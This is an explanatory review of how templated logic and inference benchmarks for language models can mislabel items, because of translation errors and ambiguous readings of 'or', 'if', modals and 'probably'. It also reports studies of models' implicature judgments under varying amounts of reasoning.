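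The researchers argue that the changed answers reflect a failure to recognize equivalence rather than greater difficulty. They point out that, between two rewritten versions, o3 went from right to wrong on 12.5% of problems and from wrong to right on 10.8%. These similar rates show that the two rewritten versions are about equally hard, but both could still be harder than the original. Given p, a solver can conclude q directly from "if p, then q", but has to rule out "not p" first when the rule is written as "not p, or q". Some of the drop may therefore come from this extra step rather than from failing to recognize equivalence.

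Another experiment suggests that misreading isn't the only problem. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B a diagram of each problem's logic, written out as text, alongside the English. After training with these diagrams, its accuracy on the mixed version was 63.9%, compared with 63.5% without them. If the model's main difficulty had been extracting the logic from the English, the diagrams should have helped more. But a model of that size may not have been able to use them.

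### How small translation errors add up

Two logically equivalent formulas may not have equivalent English versions, and any dataset whose English comes from a language model faces the same risk of mismatch. ProverQA, which Qi, Ma and colleagues (2025) presented in *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation*, is a widely used example. It has 1,500 problems at three levels of difficulty, generated with a theorem prover and Llama 3.1 70B. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) recommends it for its natural, varied language and its worked solutions in both symbols and English. The prover checks the logical structure before the language model writes the text, but Zheng and colleagues object that it is unclear whether the English preserves that structure. When ProverQA appeared, models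 got barely half of the hard problems right, and without a check on the English it is impossible to tell how many of the errors were caused by faults in the dataset.

Even a low error rate matters if a problem has many clauses. If a language model gets the meaning of each clause wrong with probability e, independently of the others, then a problem with n clauses contains at least one altered clause with probability 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. For an error rate of 1% and 50 clauses, this is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

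| Errors per clause | 10 clauses | 50 clauses | 100 clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 3% | 26% | 78% | 95% |

The table gives the share of problems with an altered clause. Fewer would have a wrong label, because many alterations leave the answer the same, particularly if they affect a distractor. But as the table shows, a 95% pass rate per clause, or a spot check of a few dozen sentences, is weak evidence that whole problems are unaltered. If the validator in the 2-SAT study missed one faulty clue per hundred clues, about 39% of the 50-clause stories would contain a clause that differs from its formula. Longer problems would contain more errors, so measured accuracy would fall with length even if the models reasoned perfectly.

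### Translating the text back into logic

QMFOL guards against such errors with *round-trip verification*. A model translates the text back into formulas, and the program accepts the text only if the prover still finds the intended label. After too many failures, the program discards the problem. This check makes wrong labels less likely, but it has several weaknesses.

A label can stay the same when a formula changes. In the earlier example about student laptops, one rule was that every student who has a library card and has returned every book can borrow a laptop. If the English version leaves out the condition about returning books, it still follows that every student who has paid the fee can borrow a laptop, so the label is still True and the problem passes. But the rule now has one condition instead of two, so the width recorded in the dataset is greater than the width of the text.

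The check works best when an error breaks a proof. If the text of a True or False problem loses a rule that the proof needs, the prover can no longer reach the conclusion or its negation, so the label becomes Unknown and the program rejects the text. The check can never detect a lost rule in an Unknown problem, because removing premises can't make anything new follow, so the label stays Unknown. Mistakes in distractors are also hard to detect, since distractors don't affect the label.

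Comparing each recovered formula with its original would be stricter than comparing labels. The 2-SAT validator does something like this for every clause, although it ignores the connective. A complete check would also compare the connectives ("and", "or" and "if"). Predicate names complicate this, because the model that translates the text back into logic may choose different ones. When Liu and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B translate their mixed problems into logic, only 15.3% of the results matched the originals exactly, mostly because the names differed, but 73.6% had the right structure. A program could therefore match the names first and then compare the structures. With a translator this weak, however, the check would still reject many good texts because of the translator's mistakes.

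Another weakness is that Zheng and colleagues used the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2 in reasoning mode, to translate in both directions. If a model consistently misunderstands an expression, its two errors can cancel out. For example, the formula might mean that every student who has paid has a library card. The model might write "Only students who have paid have a library card", which means that nobody has a card without paying. If it then misreads "only" in the same way, it recovers the original formula and the prover finds no error. Someone who later takes the test and reads the sentence correctly would be marked wrong. Using a different model for the return translation would reduce this risk, but two models with similar training might share the same misunderstanding, so people would still need to check a sample. Zheng and colleagues also included DeepSeek-V3.2 among the models they tested,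 and it may have had an advantage on text that it had written and successfully translated back.

Round-trip verification also can't detect a conflict between the meanings of words. QMFOL's instructions call for independent predicates, where no fact about one implies a fact about another, but the problem about multiples of 2 and Mersenne numbers broke this rule. The translation back into logic can be perfect even so, because each phrase becomes a separate symbol and the connection between their meanings disappears. A model that has learned some mathematics still recognizes the connection, as DeepSeek-V3.2 did.

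Finally, the check may favour text that is easy to parse. This is an inference from the method; Zheng and colleagues did not measure it. A text passes only if a language model can recover formulas with the right label from it, so the check is more likely to reject indirect or unusual wording, even when a person would understand it. That would remove some of the texts that could show whether models misread natural language.

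The instructions for writing QMFOL's text already ask for one sentence per formula and suggest fixed openings such as "For every student", so the sentences vary in subject matter but follow their formulas almost as closely as a template would. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 99% on QMFOL, could therefore be much less accurate on problems told as stories. To find out how much the filter matters, researchers could keep the rejected texts, have people identify the ones that express the original logic correctly, and test models on those as well.

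## Do "if", "or" and "probably" mean what the template's logic says?

These words often mean what the template's logic says, but when they don't, a label that is correct for the formula can be wrong for the English sentence. "Or" sometimes rules out "both", "if" often suggests "only if", and linguists and philosophers still disagree about some inferences with "must" and "might". Some of the errors that researchers count against models are therefore disagreements about what a word means, though others are errors on any reading.

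### "Or" with and without "both"

*Inclusive* "or" means that at least one of two statements is true, and *exclusive* "or" means that exactly one is. The "or" in a job advertisement for people with a degree in physics or mathematics is inclusive, because people with both can apply. The "or" in a menu that offers soup or salad with the main course is usually exclusive. Logic programs use the inclusive meaning unless someone specifies otherwise.

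The difference can reverse an answer. In one family of 2-SAT problems, the generator built by Es-sebbani and colleagues has to force a statement x to be true, but it can only write clauses with two parts. It therefore introduces a helper statement, a, and writes two clauses:

- x or a
- x or not a

The question is whether both clauses can be true at once. The table goes through the four possibilities.

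| x | a | "x or a", inclusive | "x or not a", inclusive | "x or a", exclusive | "x or not a", exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True | False | True |
| True | False | True | True | True | False |
| False | True | True | False | True | False |
| False | False | False | True | False | True |

With inclusive "or", both clauses are true whenever x is true, so the answer is yes. With exclusive "or", one clause is always false, so the answer is no.

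Five of the six templates for these problems avoid the ambiguity by adding "(or both)" to every clause. The sixth, about a Red team and a Blue team, has only "either … or". Its two clauses might be "Either Ann is on the Red team or Ben is on the Red team" and "Either Ann is on the Red team or Ben is on the Blue team". Someone who takes "either … or" to exclude "both" would correctly answer that no such teams are possible, but this answer would count as an error under the gold label.

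This example illustrates the labelling problem, but nobody has reported it as a cause of model errors. Scores were similar across the six templates. On the 20-clause problems of this family, all seven models answered "yes" every time, including on the ten problems with the team wording, so none gave the answer that an exclusive reading requires.

Reading "or" as exclusive can only remove solutions, so it may change a "yes" to a "no" but never the reverse. Some problems are unaffected. For example, "not y or p" together with "not p or y" means that y and p are both true or both false, whichever "or" one uses. But "Ann or Ben attends", "Ben or Carl attends" and "Ann or Carl attends" can all be true only if "or" is inclusive, because then all three people can attend. If it is exclusive, each pair must consist of one person who attends and one who doesn't, which is impossible with three people.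 The number of times "or" appears therefore doesn't show whether a label depends on its meaning, but a program can check this by solving each problem with both meanings.

### "If" and "only if"

Most generators treat "if p, then q" as a *material conditional*, which is false only when p is true and q is false. When p is false, q can be true or false. In conversation, people often infer more. If Mary says "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50", most listeners conclude that he will get the money only if he mows it. "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven" suggests that the pizza is there whether or not John is hungry, so the "if" part isn't a condition at all. Philosophers call this a *biscuit conditional*, after an example about biscuits.

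| p | q | Material conditional | "Only if" added | Biscuit reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True | True |
| True | False | False | False | False |
| False | True | True | False | True |
| False | False | True | True | False |

Suppose a problem states "if p, then q" and "not p", and asks whether q is true. On the material reading, q can be true or false, so the label is Unknown. If "if" is read as "if and only if", q must be false, and on the biscuit reading it must be true. The correct label for a single template can therefore be True, False or Unknown, depending on what fills its slots.

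Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues put such questions to 25 models and 313 people in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish (*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2026). In the critical items, the models and people are told that the condition is false, for example that nobody has mowed the lawn, and then asked whether the result is true "based on what Mary says". The researchers counted "no" as correct for sentences like the one about the lawn and "yes" for sentences like the one about the pizza.

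People gave the expected answer more than 88% of the time for the first kind but only 57% of the time for the second. Twelve of the models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly followed the truth table and so missed both expected answers. Eight others, including Llama 3.3 70B and Kimi K2, treated every "if" as "if and only if". Llama 3.3 gave the expected answer for 97% of the lawn-type items and 17% of the pizza-type ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 11% and 3%. Models did as well as people when the condition was true and the text settled the result.

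Morosi and colleagues wanted to know whether models interpret conditionals as people do. The scoring suits that purpose, but the scores don't measure logic. In a test like QMFOL, the lawn item would be labelled Unknown, so a model that followed the truth table would be right and Llama 3.3 would be wrong. Scored that way, the same answers would rank the models in nearly the opposite order.

The question's wording also makes some answers ambiguous. "No" could mean that Paul didn't get the money, or only that Mary's words don't show he did. Someone who reads her words strictly literally could mean the second and still match the target. The researchers sorted people's answers into true, false and undetermined but describe sorting the models' answers only into true and false, which leaves no clear place for a model's "it's impossible to tell".

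Adding "only if" can also make a textbook fallacy valid. On the material reading, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50" and "Paul got €50" don't imply that he mowed the lawn, but the conclusion does follow if mowing was the only way to get the money. A model that draws this conclusion may be making a logical mistake or reasoning correctly from a stronger premise than the formula contains. Asking the model whether Paul could have got the money another way would help to tell which.

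### Is the truth table right about "if"?

Even without "only if", the material conditional is a poor account of the English "if". Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, write that experts almost universally reject it, although many tests of language models still assume it. They give two examples of how it fails.

The first is "No student will fail if she studies hard". On the material reading, this means that "if she studies hard, she will fail" is false of every student. That conditional is false only of a student who studies hard and doesn't fail. So the sentence would entail that every student studies hard, which it clearly doesn't.

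In the second example, there is a 10% chance that someone flips a fair coin. If someone does, the chance of heads is 50%, however unlikely the flip is. But the material conditional "if someone flips the coin, it lands heads" is true whenever nobody flips it (90%) and when someone does and it lands heads (5%), so its probability is 95%.

The most popular alternative is that "if p, then q" means that q is true in all the relevant situations in which p is true. Situations in which p is false then don't help to make the sentence true. This changes which inferences are valid:

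- If you strike the match, it will light. So if you soak the match in water and strike it, it will light.
- If it's raining, it's not raining hard. So if it's raining hard, it's not raining.

Both arguments are valid for the material conditional, but Holliday and colleagues use them as counterexamples to it. The models they tested mostly rejected such arguments, as people do. A test with labels from the truth table would have marked those answers wrong. This could happen in practice, since *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey of the field, presents the match inference as an example of a strict rule that conditional reasoning should follow.

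Much of what templated tests cover doesn't depend on this dispute. The theories agree that applying a simple rule to a fact, as in the problem about Bob, is valid. They differ on problems that involve strengthening a condition, reversing and negating a rule, denying a conditional, or putting one "if" inside another.

### What Holliday and colleagues tested

The researchers asked 29 models questions such as whether one can infer "Mary didn't go" from "If Mary went, Sue went" and "Sue didn't go". They wrote 20 examples of each pattern, with help from language models, and another 20 with nonsense words such as "flugel" and "zargled". They also varied the order of the premises. The table gives some of the patterns in shortened form.

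| Pattern | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Modus tollens | If Mary went, Sue went. Sue didn't go. So Mary didn't go. | Valid |
| Affirming the consequent | If Mary went, Sue went. Sue went. So Mary went. | Invalid |
| Splitting "must" over "or" | The keys must be upstairs or downstairs. So they must be upstairs, or they must be downstairs. | Invalid |
| Joining two "mights" | The keys might be upstairs and might be downstairs. So they might be both upstairs and downstairs. | Invalid |
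| Modus tollens with "must" | If Mary went, Sue must have gone. It's not the case that Sue must have gone. So Mary didn't go. | Disputed |
| Free choice | John might clean his room or go to the lecture. So he might clean his room, and he might go to the lecture. | Disputed |

Theorists usually agree on what people's judgments are but disagree about how to explain them. For instance, one theorist may call an inference invalid, while another calls it valid and says that a word changes its meaning partway through. Holliday and colleagues scored accuracy only on patterns that are uncontroversially valid or invalid. They ran no experiment with people, so for the other patterns they compared the models' responses with the human judgments that experts report in the literature.

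On the uncontroversial patterns, Llama 3.1 405B did best without step-by-step reasoning, with 89.5% correct, where guessing would give 50%. With reasoning, GPT-4 Turbo reached 91.5%. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. Almost all of the tested models accepted both arguments about the keys, and accepting either is a mistake on any theory.

Models' rates of "yes" answers to the ordinary and nonsense versions of a pattern were strongly correlated (0.85, where 1 is a perfect correlation), so world knowledge explains little of the overall results. But using nonsense words can't settle a dispute about what "if" means, because the "if" is still there. It can even hide the problem. People reject the match argument because they know that wet matches don't light, but they have no such knowledge about a "zargled flugel".

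Replacing "infer" with "deduce" or "conclude" in the question made little difference on the one pattern where the researchers tried it. Asking "Is this form of argument logically valid?" made some models accept fewer fallacies, but some also accepted fewer valid arguments.

### Inconsistent answers about "must" and "might"

Modus tollens can fail when the consequent contains "must". Suppose you know that Sue goes wherever Mary goes, but not whether Mary went to the wedding. You can say that if Mary went, Sue must have gone. You can also say that it's not the case that Sue must have gone, because both may have stayed at home. It doesn't follow that Mary didn't go. The first "must" concerns what is certain on the assumption that Mary went, and the second concerns what is certain without that assumption.

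Many models accepted this argument but rejected it when the second premise was "Sue might not have gone". They also accepted that if Sue might not have gone, then it's not the case that she must have gone. These three answers can't all be right, because if the "might not" premise implies the "not must" premise, any conclusion that follows with the "not must" premise also follows when the "might not" premise replaces it.

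The inconsistency is stronger evidence of a reasoning failure than a low score on either argument, because it doesn't depend on which theory of "must" is correct. Holliday and colleagues suggest that the models overgeneralize from ordinary modus tollens. The "not must" version repeats the phrase from the conditional and adds "not", as a textbook example would, while the "might not" version has a different form.

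The researchers found the same inconsistency with "or", in arguments that begin "Either Fido is inside or Fido must be in the garden". Even the GPT-4 models were inconsistent, with and without step-by-step reasoning. When they asked leading models all three questions in one conversation, the answers were still often inconsistent and depended heavily on the order of the questions.

Another disputed pattern puts one "if" inside another. Suppose that in a basketball championship the Lakers have a 60% chance of winning, the Warriors 35% and the Celtics 5%. Two premises are then certain or likely:

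- If the Warriors don't win, then if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will. (Certain, as there are only three teams.)
- The Warriors won't win. (65%)

It does not follow that, if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics probably will. Without the Lakers, the Warriors have 35 chances in 40 and the Celtics only 5, so the Celtics' probability of winning is 12.5%. The models that did best on the other patterns all said that the conclusion followed when they answered directly, and most of them still said so surprisingly often after reasoning.

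Here too, the label depends on the meaning of "if". Read as a material conditional, "if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will" is true whenever either team wins, and the probability of that is 65%. On that reading, the conclusion is likely and the models were right. This defence isn't very convincing for models that had rejected the match argument, since the material reading makes that argument valid too.

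Free choice is harder to judge. Under standard theories, "John might clean his room or go to the lecture" doesn't entail that he might do each, but many speakers think it does. Many models, like some linguists, accepted the inference from that sentence but rejected it from "John might clean his room or he might go to the lecture". However, most of the models also treated the two sentences as equivalent, which is hard to reconcile with accepting the inference from only one of them.

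### "Probably" and the competence floor

Holliday and colleagues left "probably" for later research, and Hasan, Greff and Grissom studied it in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (July 2026). They generated 14,320 prompts from 15 templates and tested 29 models. The templates cover ten valid patterns and three invalid ones. One valid pattern is inferring "Ann might be at the party" from "Ann is probably going to be at the party", and one invalid pattern is the reverse.

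Each question has an affirmative and a negated form, such as "Is it true that…?" and "Is it false that…?". The gold label is "yes" for valid patterns in the affirmative form and invalid patterns in the negated form, and "no" for the other two combinations.

Hasan and colleagues use this design to detect *answer bias*, a tendency to say "yes" or "no" regardless of the question. They calculate a model's accuracy separately on questions labelled "yes" and questions labelled "no", giving the valid and invalid groups equal weight in each calculation. The lower accuracy is the *competence floor*. A model that always gives the same answer has a floor of 0, and one that guesses has a floor of about 0.5.

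Qwen3 0.6B shows why this is useful. It averaged 93.8% on the two groups labelled "yes" (99.7% and 87.8%) but only 9.5% on the two labelled "no" (16.0% and 3.0%). Its overall accuracy of 54.8% makes it look slightly better than guessing, but its floor of 0.095 shows that it said "yes" to almost everything.

Only 9 of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5. The next table gives results for seven models, and its last column applies the same idea to the affirmative questions alone, using the published accuracies for valid and invalid patterns.

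| Model | Overall accuracy | Floor | Floor without negated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.8% | 0.675 | 0.977 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.1% | 0.642 | 0.648 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.6% | 0.570 | 0.870 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 72.4% | 0.526 | 0.727 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 65.6% | 0.455 | 0.671 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 55.6% | 0.218 | 0.349 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 54.8% | 0.095 | 0.030 |

Without the negated questions, 10 of the 29 models exceed 0.5, so the result for the weaker models still holds. But Gemma 4 31B rises from 0.675 to 0.977, and Claude Opus 4.7 rises from 0.570 to 0.870. For these two, the low floor comes mainly from the negated questions, some of which have doubtful labels.

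All these figures are for immediate answers. The prompts included no solved examples, the researchers switched off reasoning wherever they could, and the scoring used only the first token of the answer. Reasoning greatly improved GPT-5.4's accuracy on QMFOL, so these models might also do much better here if they could reason before answering.

### When "not shown" becomes "false"

Suppose the premise is "Ann might be at the party". The gold label for "Is it true that it is probable that Ann will be at the party?" is "no", which is reasonable, because the premise doesn't show that it's probable. The gold label for "Is it false that it is probable…?" is "yes", but the premise doesn't show that it's false either. In a test with three labels, "it is probable that Ann will be at the party" would be Unknown. The "yes" label treats it as False, as the closed-world convention would.

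Three of the five question forms have doubtful labels when the pattern is invalid: "Is it false that…?", "Is it incorrect that…?" and "Is it not probable that…?". "Is it invalid to conclude that…?" doesn't, because "yes" is clearly correct. Gemma 4 31B scored 100% on the questions about what is valid or invalid to conclude, and between 85% and 88% on the other three forms. A model that answered "no" to every question with a doubtful label and got everything else right would score about 87% on those three. Other combinations of errors could produce the same scores, but the match suggests that much of this model's apparent weakness comes from the labels.

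A second ambiguity comes from the word "not". "Is it not correct that Ann might come?" can be a request for agreement, like "Ann might come, right?", and someone who agrees will say "yes". Read literally, the question is whether the statement is incorrect, so someone who agrees with the statement should say "no". Hasan and colleagues compared this wording with the prefixes in "incorrect" and "invalid", keeping the content and the gold label the same.

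| Model | "Incorrect" or "invalid" | "Not correct" or "not valid" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.7% | 59.1% |
| Average of all 29 | 52.3% | 33.6% |

The largest gap, for Gemma 4 12B, is 64 percentage points. Accuracy of 14% or 18% means the models quite consistently gave the opposite of the gold label, as they would if they took the question as a request for agreement. Reversing the labels would give Claude Sonnet 4.6 a score of 82.5%. Hasan and colleagues suggest that the ambiguous wording confuses models, but a confused model would score about 50%. "Does it not follow that…?" had a similar effect, with an average accuracy of 29%, compared with 49% to 58% for the other negated forms.

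Together, these two readings limit how high the floor can go. A model could make no logical mistakes but still answer "no" whenever the premises fail to show that something is false, and treat "Does it not follow…?" as a request for agreement. It would then get only one of the five negated forms right on invalid patterns. Its accuracy on questions labelled "yes" would be the average of 100% and 20%, so its floor would be 0.6, below the actual floors of the three best models.

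The subject matter also affects the labels. One invalid pattern goes from "A is probable" and "B is probable" to "A and B are probable together". It fails because two independent events that each have a 60% chance have only a 36% chance of both happening. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this inference 96% of the time when it was about two people at the same party, but only 56% of the time when it was about one person who will probably attend an event and probably give a presentation. Hasan and colleagues treat the two versions as logically identical. But someone who gives a presentation at an event normally attends it, so if the presentation is probable, attending and presenting together are probable too. Accepting the inference here may show knowledge of how events work, much as DeepSeek-V3.2 used what it knew about Mersenne numbers.

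"Must" causes a similar difficulty. The benchmark counts the step from "Ann must be at the party" to "Ann will probably be at the party" as valid, taking "must" to express certainty. But the premise can also mean that Ann is obliged to be there, and people don't always meet their obligations. Holliday and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by writing "must have been at the wedding", which is hard to read as an obligation.

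### Formulas that don't match their prompts

In two of the templates, the formula printed in the paper is invalid although the English prompt is valid. The pattern that Hasan and colleagues call "chancy modus tollens" has this formula, where Pr means "probably":

Pr(φ → ψ), Pr(¬ψ) ⇒ Pr(¬φ)

Let φ be "Ann comes" and ψ be "Ben comes", and suppose the possibilities have these probabilities:

| What happens | Probability |
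|---|---|
| Both come | 0.4 |
| Only Ann comes | 0.4 |
| Neither comes | 0.2 |

The material conditional "if Ann comes, Ben comes" is true in the first and last rows, so its probability is 0.6. Ben stays away in the last two rows, which have a combined probability of 0.6. Both premises are therefore probable. But Ann stays away only in the last row, which has a probability of 0.2, so the conclusion is not probable and the formula is invalid.

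The prompt gives "if Ann comes, Ben comes" as certain, not just *probably* true, and this rules out the middle row. Ann is then absent whenever Ben is, so her absence is at least as probable as his, and the inference is valid.

The pattern "conditional to comparative" has the same mismatch. Its formula goes from "probably, if Ann comes, Ben comes" to "Ben is at least as likely to come as Ann". In the table, Ann has a probability of 0.8 and Ben 0.4. The prompt again states the conditional without "probably", which makes the inference valid.

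The formulas still fail under a different theory of "if", on which "probably, if Ann comes, Ben comes" means that Ben is likely to come given that Ann does. If the three rows have probabilities of 0.45, 0.4 and 0.15, Ben comes in about 53% of the cases in which Ann does, and he stays away with a probability of 0.55. But the probability that Ann stays away is still only 0.15, and she is still more likely to come than he is.

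The models received only the prompts, so these mismatches didn't affect their scores. But anyone who used the formulas to write new prompts would label invalid arguments "valid".

The definition of "probably" as a probability of at least 0.5 has a smaller problem. If Ann's chance of coming is exactly 0.5, by this definition she will probably come and probably not come. Yet in one of the benchmark's valid patterns, "probably" excludes "probably not". Requiring a probability of more than 0.5 would fix this. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern and "conditional to comparative" rest on assumptions that a competent reasoner could question. Nine models still have a floor above 0.5 when both patterns are left out.

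### Choosing a label when the meaning is in doubt

The simplest remedy is to state the intended meaning in the sentence, as "(or both)" does. This makes the correct answer unambiguous but the English less natural, since hardly anyone adds "or both" when planning a party. It also prevents the designer from learning how a model reads a plain "or". To learn that, the designer can keep the plain wording, compute the answer under each reading, and record which reading the model's answer fits.

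Another option is to ask sets of questions whose answers must be consistent with each other, as Holliday and colleagues did with "might not" and "not must". Such sets can expose a mistake even when experts disagree about the individual answers. But they can't show which answer is wrong, and a model that misreads a word the same way every time will pass.

Designers can also check their labels against people's judgments. Tarunesh and colleagues had two annotators label five examples from each of their templates. Agreement was high overall, but for one template half of the annotators' labels were "entailment" and half were "neutral". The template's premise is that toothpaste and eyeliner are on a table and that Jane asked for the eyeliner, and its hypothesis is that she didn't ask for the toothpaste. The gold label is "entailment", so a model that answers "neutral" is marked wrong even though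 half of the human labels were the same.

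## What have templates shown about "some", "or" and unstated meaning?

Template-based tests have shown that most models read "some" and "or" more literally when they reason before answering. A model that at first takes "some" to mean "some but not all" often drops that reading as it reasons. With reasoning, the same models usually get better at inferences that depend on context, such as working out what an indirect answer means. However, the results depend on how the question is worded, and tests with sentences from real conversations confirm only some of these results.

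Linguists call the inference from "some" to "not all" a *scalar implicature*, because "some" and "all" lie on a scale from weaker to stronger. "Or" and "and" form a similar scale, so "A or B" suggests "not both". This is why the labels of some 2-SAT problems were open to doubt.

### Two labels for one pair

*Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) presented IMPPRES, a set of more than 25,000 sentence pairs that test implicatures and presuppositions. Linguists wrote the templates, and a program filled them from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items with grammatical tags. The tags keep the sentences grammatical, but some sentences make little sense, such as "Sabrina only reveals this pasta".

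The implicature pairs cover scales such as "some" and "all", "or" and "and", "can" and "have to", "good" and "excellent", and "run" and "sprint". For each type of scale, the program produces 100 groups of 12 pairs. Six pairs in each group are targets, whose label depends on how the sentences are read. The table shows these six pairs for "some" and "all", using a simple sentence.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Literal label | Pragmatic label |
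|---|---|---|---|
| Some boys play | Not all boys play | Neutral | Entailment |
| Not all boys play | Some boys play | Neutral | Entailment |
| Some boys play | All boys play | Neutral | Contradiction |
| All boys play | Some boys play | Entailment | Contradiction |
| Not all boys play | No boys play | Neutral | Contradiction |
| No boys play | Not all boys play | Entailment | Contradiction |

The pair about teenagers who criticize Guy is of the fourth kind. LoNLI reprinted it as a contradiction, but IMPPRES also gives it the literal label "entailment". Jeretič and colleagues included both labels because people don't always draw an implicature, so a model could reasonably follow either reading. With both labels, a researcher can see which reading a model follows, if either.

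The other six pairs in each group are controls that are contradictory on both readings, such as "all" with "none" and "some" with "none". A model that fails them may not understand "not", or may not know how the two words on the scale are related. Its answers to the targets would then not be evidence of how it handles implicatures.

A *presupposition* is something a sentence takes for granted. "Jo's cat yawned" presupposes that Jo has a cat, and so do "Jo's cat didn't yawn", "Did Jo's cat yawn?" and "If Jo's cat yawned, it's OK". Ordinary entailments don't hold across these changes, so only the first sentence implies that the cat yawned. IMPPRES tests whether a model infers from all four sentences that Jo has a cat. Its controls test whether the model also wrongly infers from the last three that the cat yawned. Without these controls, a model that ignored "not" and question marks would seem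 to understand presuppositions.

In 2020, Jeretič and colleagues tested three models trained on MNLI, and only BERT reliably passed the implicature controls. On "some" and "all", 55% of BERT's answers fitted the pragmatic reading, 36% the literal one, and 9% neither. BERT treated "or" and "and" as synonyms, and did the same with "good" and "excellent", so its answers on those pairs fitted neither reading. It always inferred from "Jo's cat yawned" that Jo has a cat, but it almost never inferred from "Both flowers that bloomed died" that exactly two flowers had bloomed.

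BERT's MNLI training data contained few such inferences. Three experts examined 200 MNLI pairs, and at least two of them agreed on only three implicatures and eight presuppositions. The researchers suspect that BERT learned these inferences from ordinary text during pretraining. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the template-generated pairs.

### Varying only the amount of reasoning

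Many current models have a setting that controls how long they reason. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this setting to study implicatures in *Entertain, then Cancel*. They kept each model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) fixed and varied only how much it reasoned. The model answered immediately, after a limited number of reasoning tokens, or after reasoning until it stopped on its own, up to 8,192 tokens. A change in its answers therefore can't be due to differences in training, as it could be if two models were compared.

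A typical question gives a speaker's sentence, "Some boys play", and a second statement, "Not all boys play". It asks whether one would conclude that the speaker believes the second statement. "Yes" is the pragmatic answer and "no" the literal one. The measure is the average share of pragmatic answers:

R = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

Here n is the number of items, and r₁ is the share of a model's answers to the first item that take the pragmatic reading. Each model answers every item three times. If it gives the pragmatic answer every time on one item and never on another, R for those two items is 50%. The effect of reasoning is R with full reasoning minus R without it. R measures how often a model chooses the pragmatic reading, and neither reading is scored as correct.

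Two theories of how people understand implicatures predict opposite effects from more reasoning. If drawing an implicature takes effort, more reasoning should produce more implicatures, but it should produce fewer if "not all" comes to mind automatically and listeners cancel it when they check the literal meaning.

In 30 of the 40 open models, reasoning significantly reduced the pragmatic reading of "some", "or" or both. In four models reasoning increased it, one became more literal only with the yes/no question, and five showed no significant change. With two words and 40 models, chance alone would produce about two significant falls. The basic test had only about 30 items per word, but Kou and colleagues repeated it on many of the models with 300 items per word, and most of the falls remained. The table gives the change in R, in percentage points, for some of the models. The last two columns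 are for a differently worded question with three possible answers.

| Model | "Some", yes/no | "Or", yes/no | "Some", three-way | "Or", three-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −37.7 | −37.7 | −34.0 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | −55.6 | −52.7 | −38.0 | −19.7 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | −34.2 | −41.1 | −26.9 | −25.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −13.7 | −21.7 | −1.2 | −3.0 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | +12.6 | +18.9 | −22.8 | −8.8 |
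| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 | −6.2 | −11.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | +10.6 | −5.1 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +8.9 | +1.9 | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +16.9 | +4.4 | not tested | not tested |

The rises on "or" for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the two DeepSeek models could be due to chance. The GPT-5 comparison is between minimal and high reasoning effort. The newer GPT-5.4 became 20 points more literal on "or" but hardly changed on "some".

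### When does the answer change?

Kou and colleagues tested when a model stops using the pragmatic reading by keeping only the first part of its finished reasoning and making it answer from there. They repeated this with longer and longer parts, from 0 to 2,048 tokens.

With no reasoning text, Qwen3-8B gave the pragmatic answer to 35.8% of the questions about "some". This share rose to 52.0% after the first 128 tokens of reasoning and fell to 1.1% by the end. "Or" showed a similar rise and fall. Most of the other models tested this way also shifted away from the pragmatic reading late in their reasoning, but several showed no early rise. In Phi-4-reasoning, for example, the share of pragmatic answers for "some" only fell, from 61.5% to 9.0%.

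In 67.4% of Qwen3-8B's reasoning texts about "some", the final answer was literal, but cutting the reasoning short at one or more earlier points produced the pragmatic answer. That figure may exaggerate how often the model settled on the pragmatic reading first, because a model whose answer fluctuated had up to eight chances to give a pragmatic one. The averages don't have this problem, but they describe how a model answers when interrupted, which is not the same as what it had concluded by then.

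Kou and colleagues expected words such as "technically" to mark the change of reading, but these words preceded it in only 20.6% of the texts where the answer changed. They also appeared in 39.1% of the texts where it didn't, so their presence doesn't indicate a change. The order of events supports the theory that models start with the implicature and cancel it later, but it is unclear what triggers the cancellation.

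### A change of reading or a habit of saying "yes"?

A model that answers "yes" more often after reasoning will seem more pragmatic on the yes/no question, however it interprets "some". Kou and colleagues checked for this in two ways. They removed the speaker's sentence to see whether the model still answered "yes" more often, and they reworded the question so that "no" became the pragmatic answer. The table shows the changes with reasoning, in points, for "some", "or" and words such as "can" combined.

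| Model | Pragmatic, usual question | "Yes" without the speaker's sentence | Pragmatic, reworded question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −15.2 | +26.9 | −3.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +19.2 | +7.9 | −13.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +10.8 | +3.9 | +5.0 |

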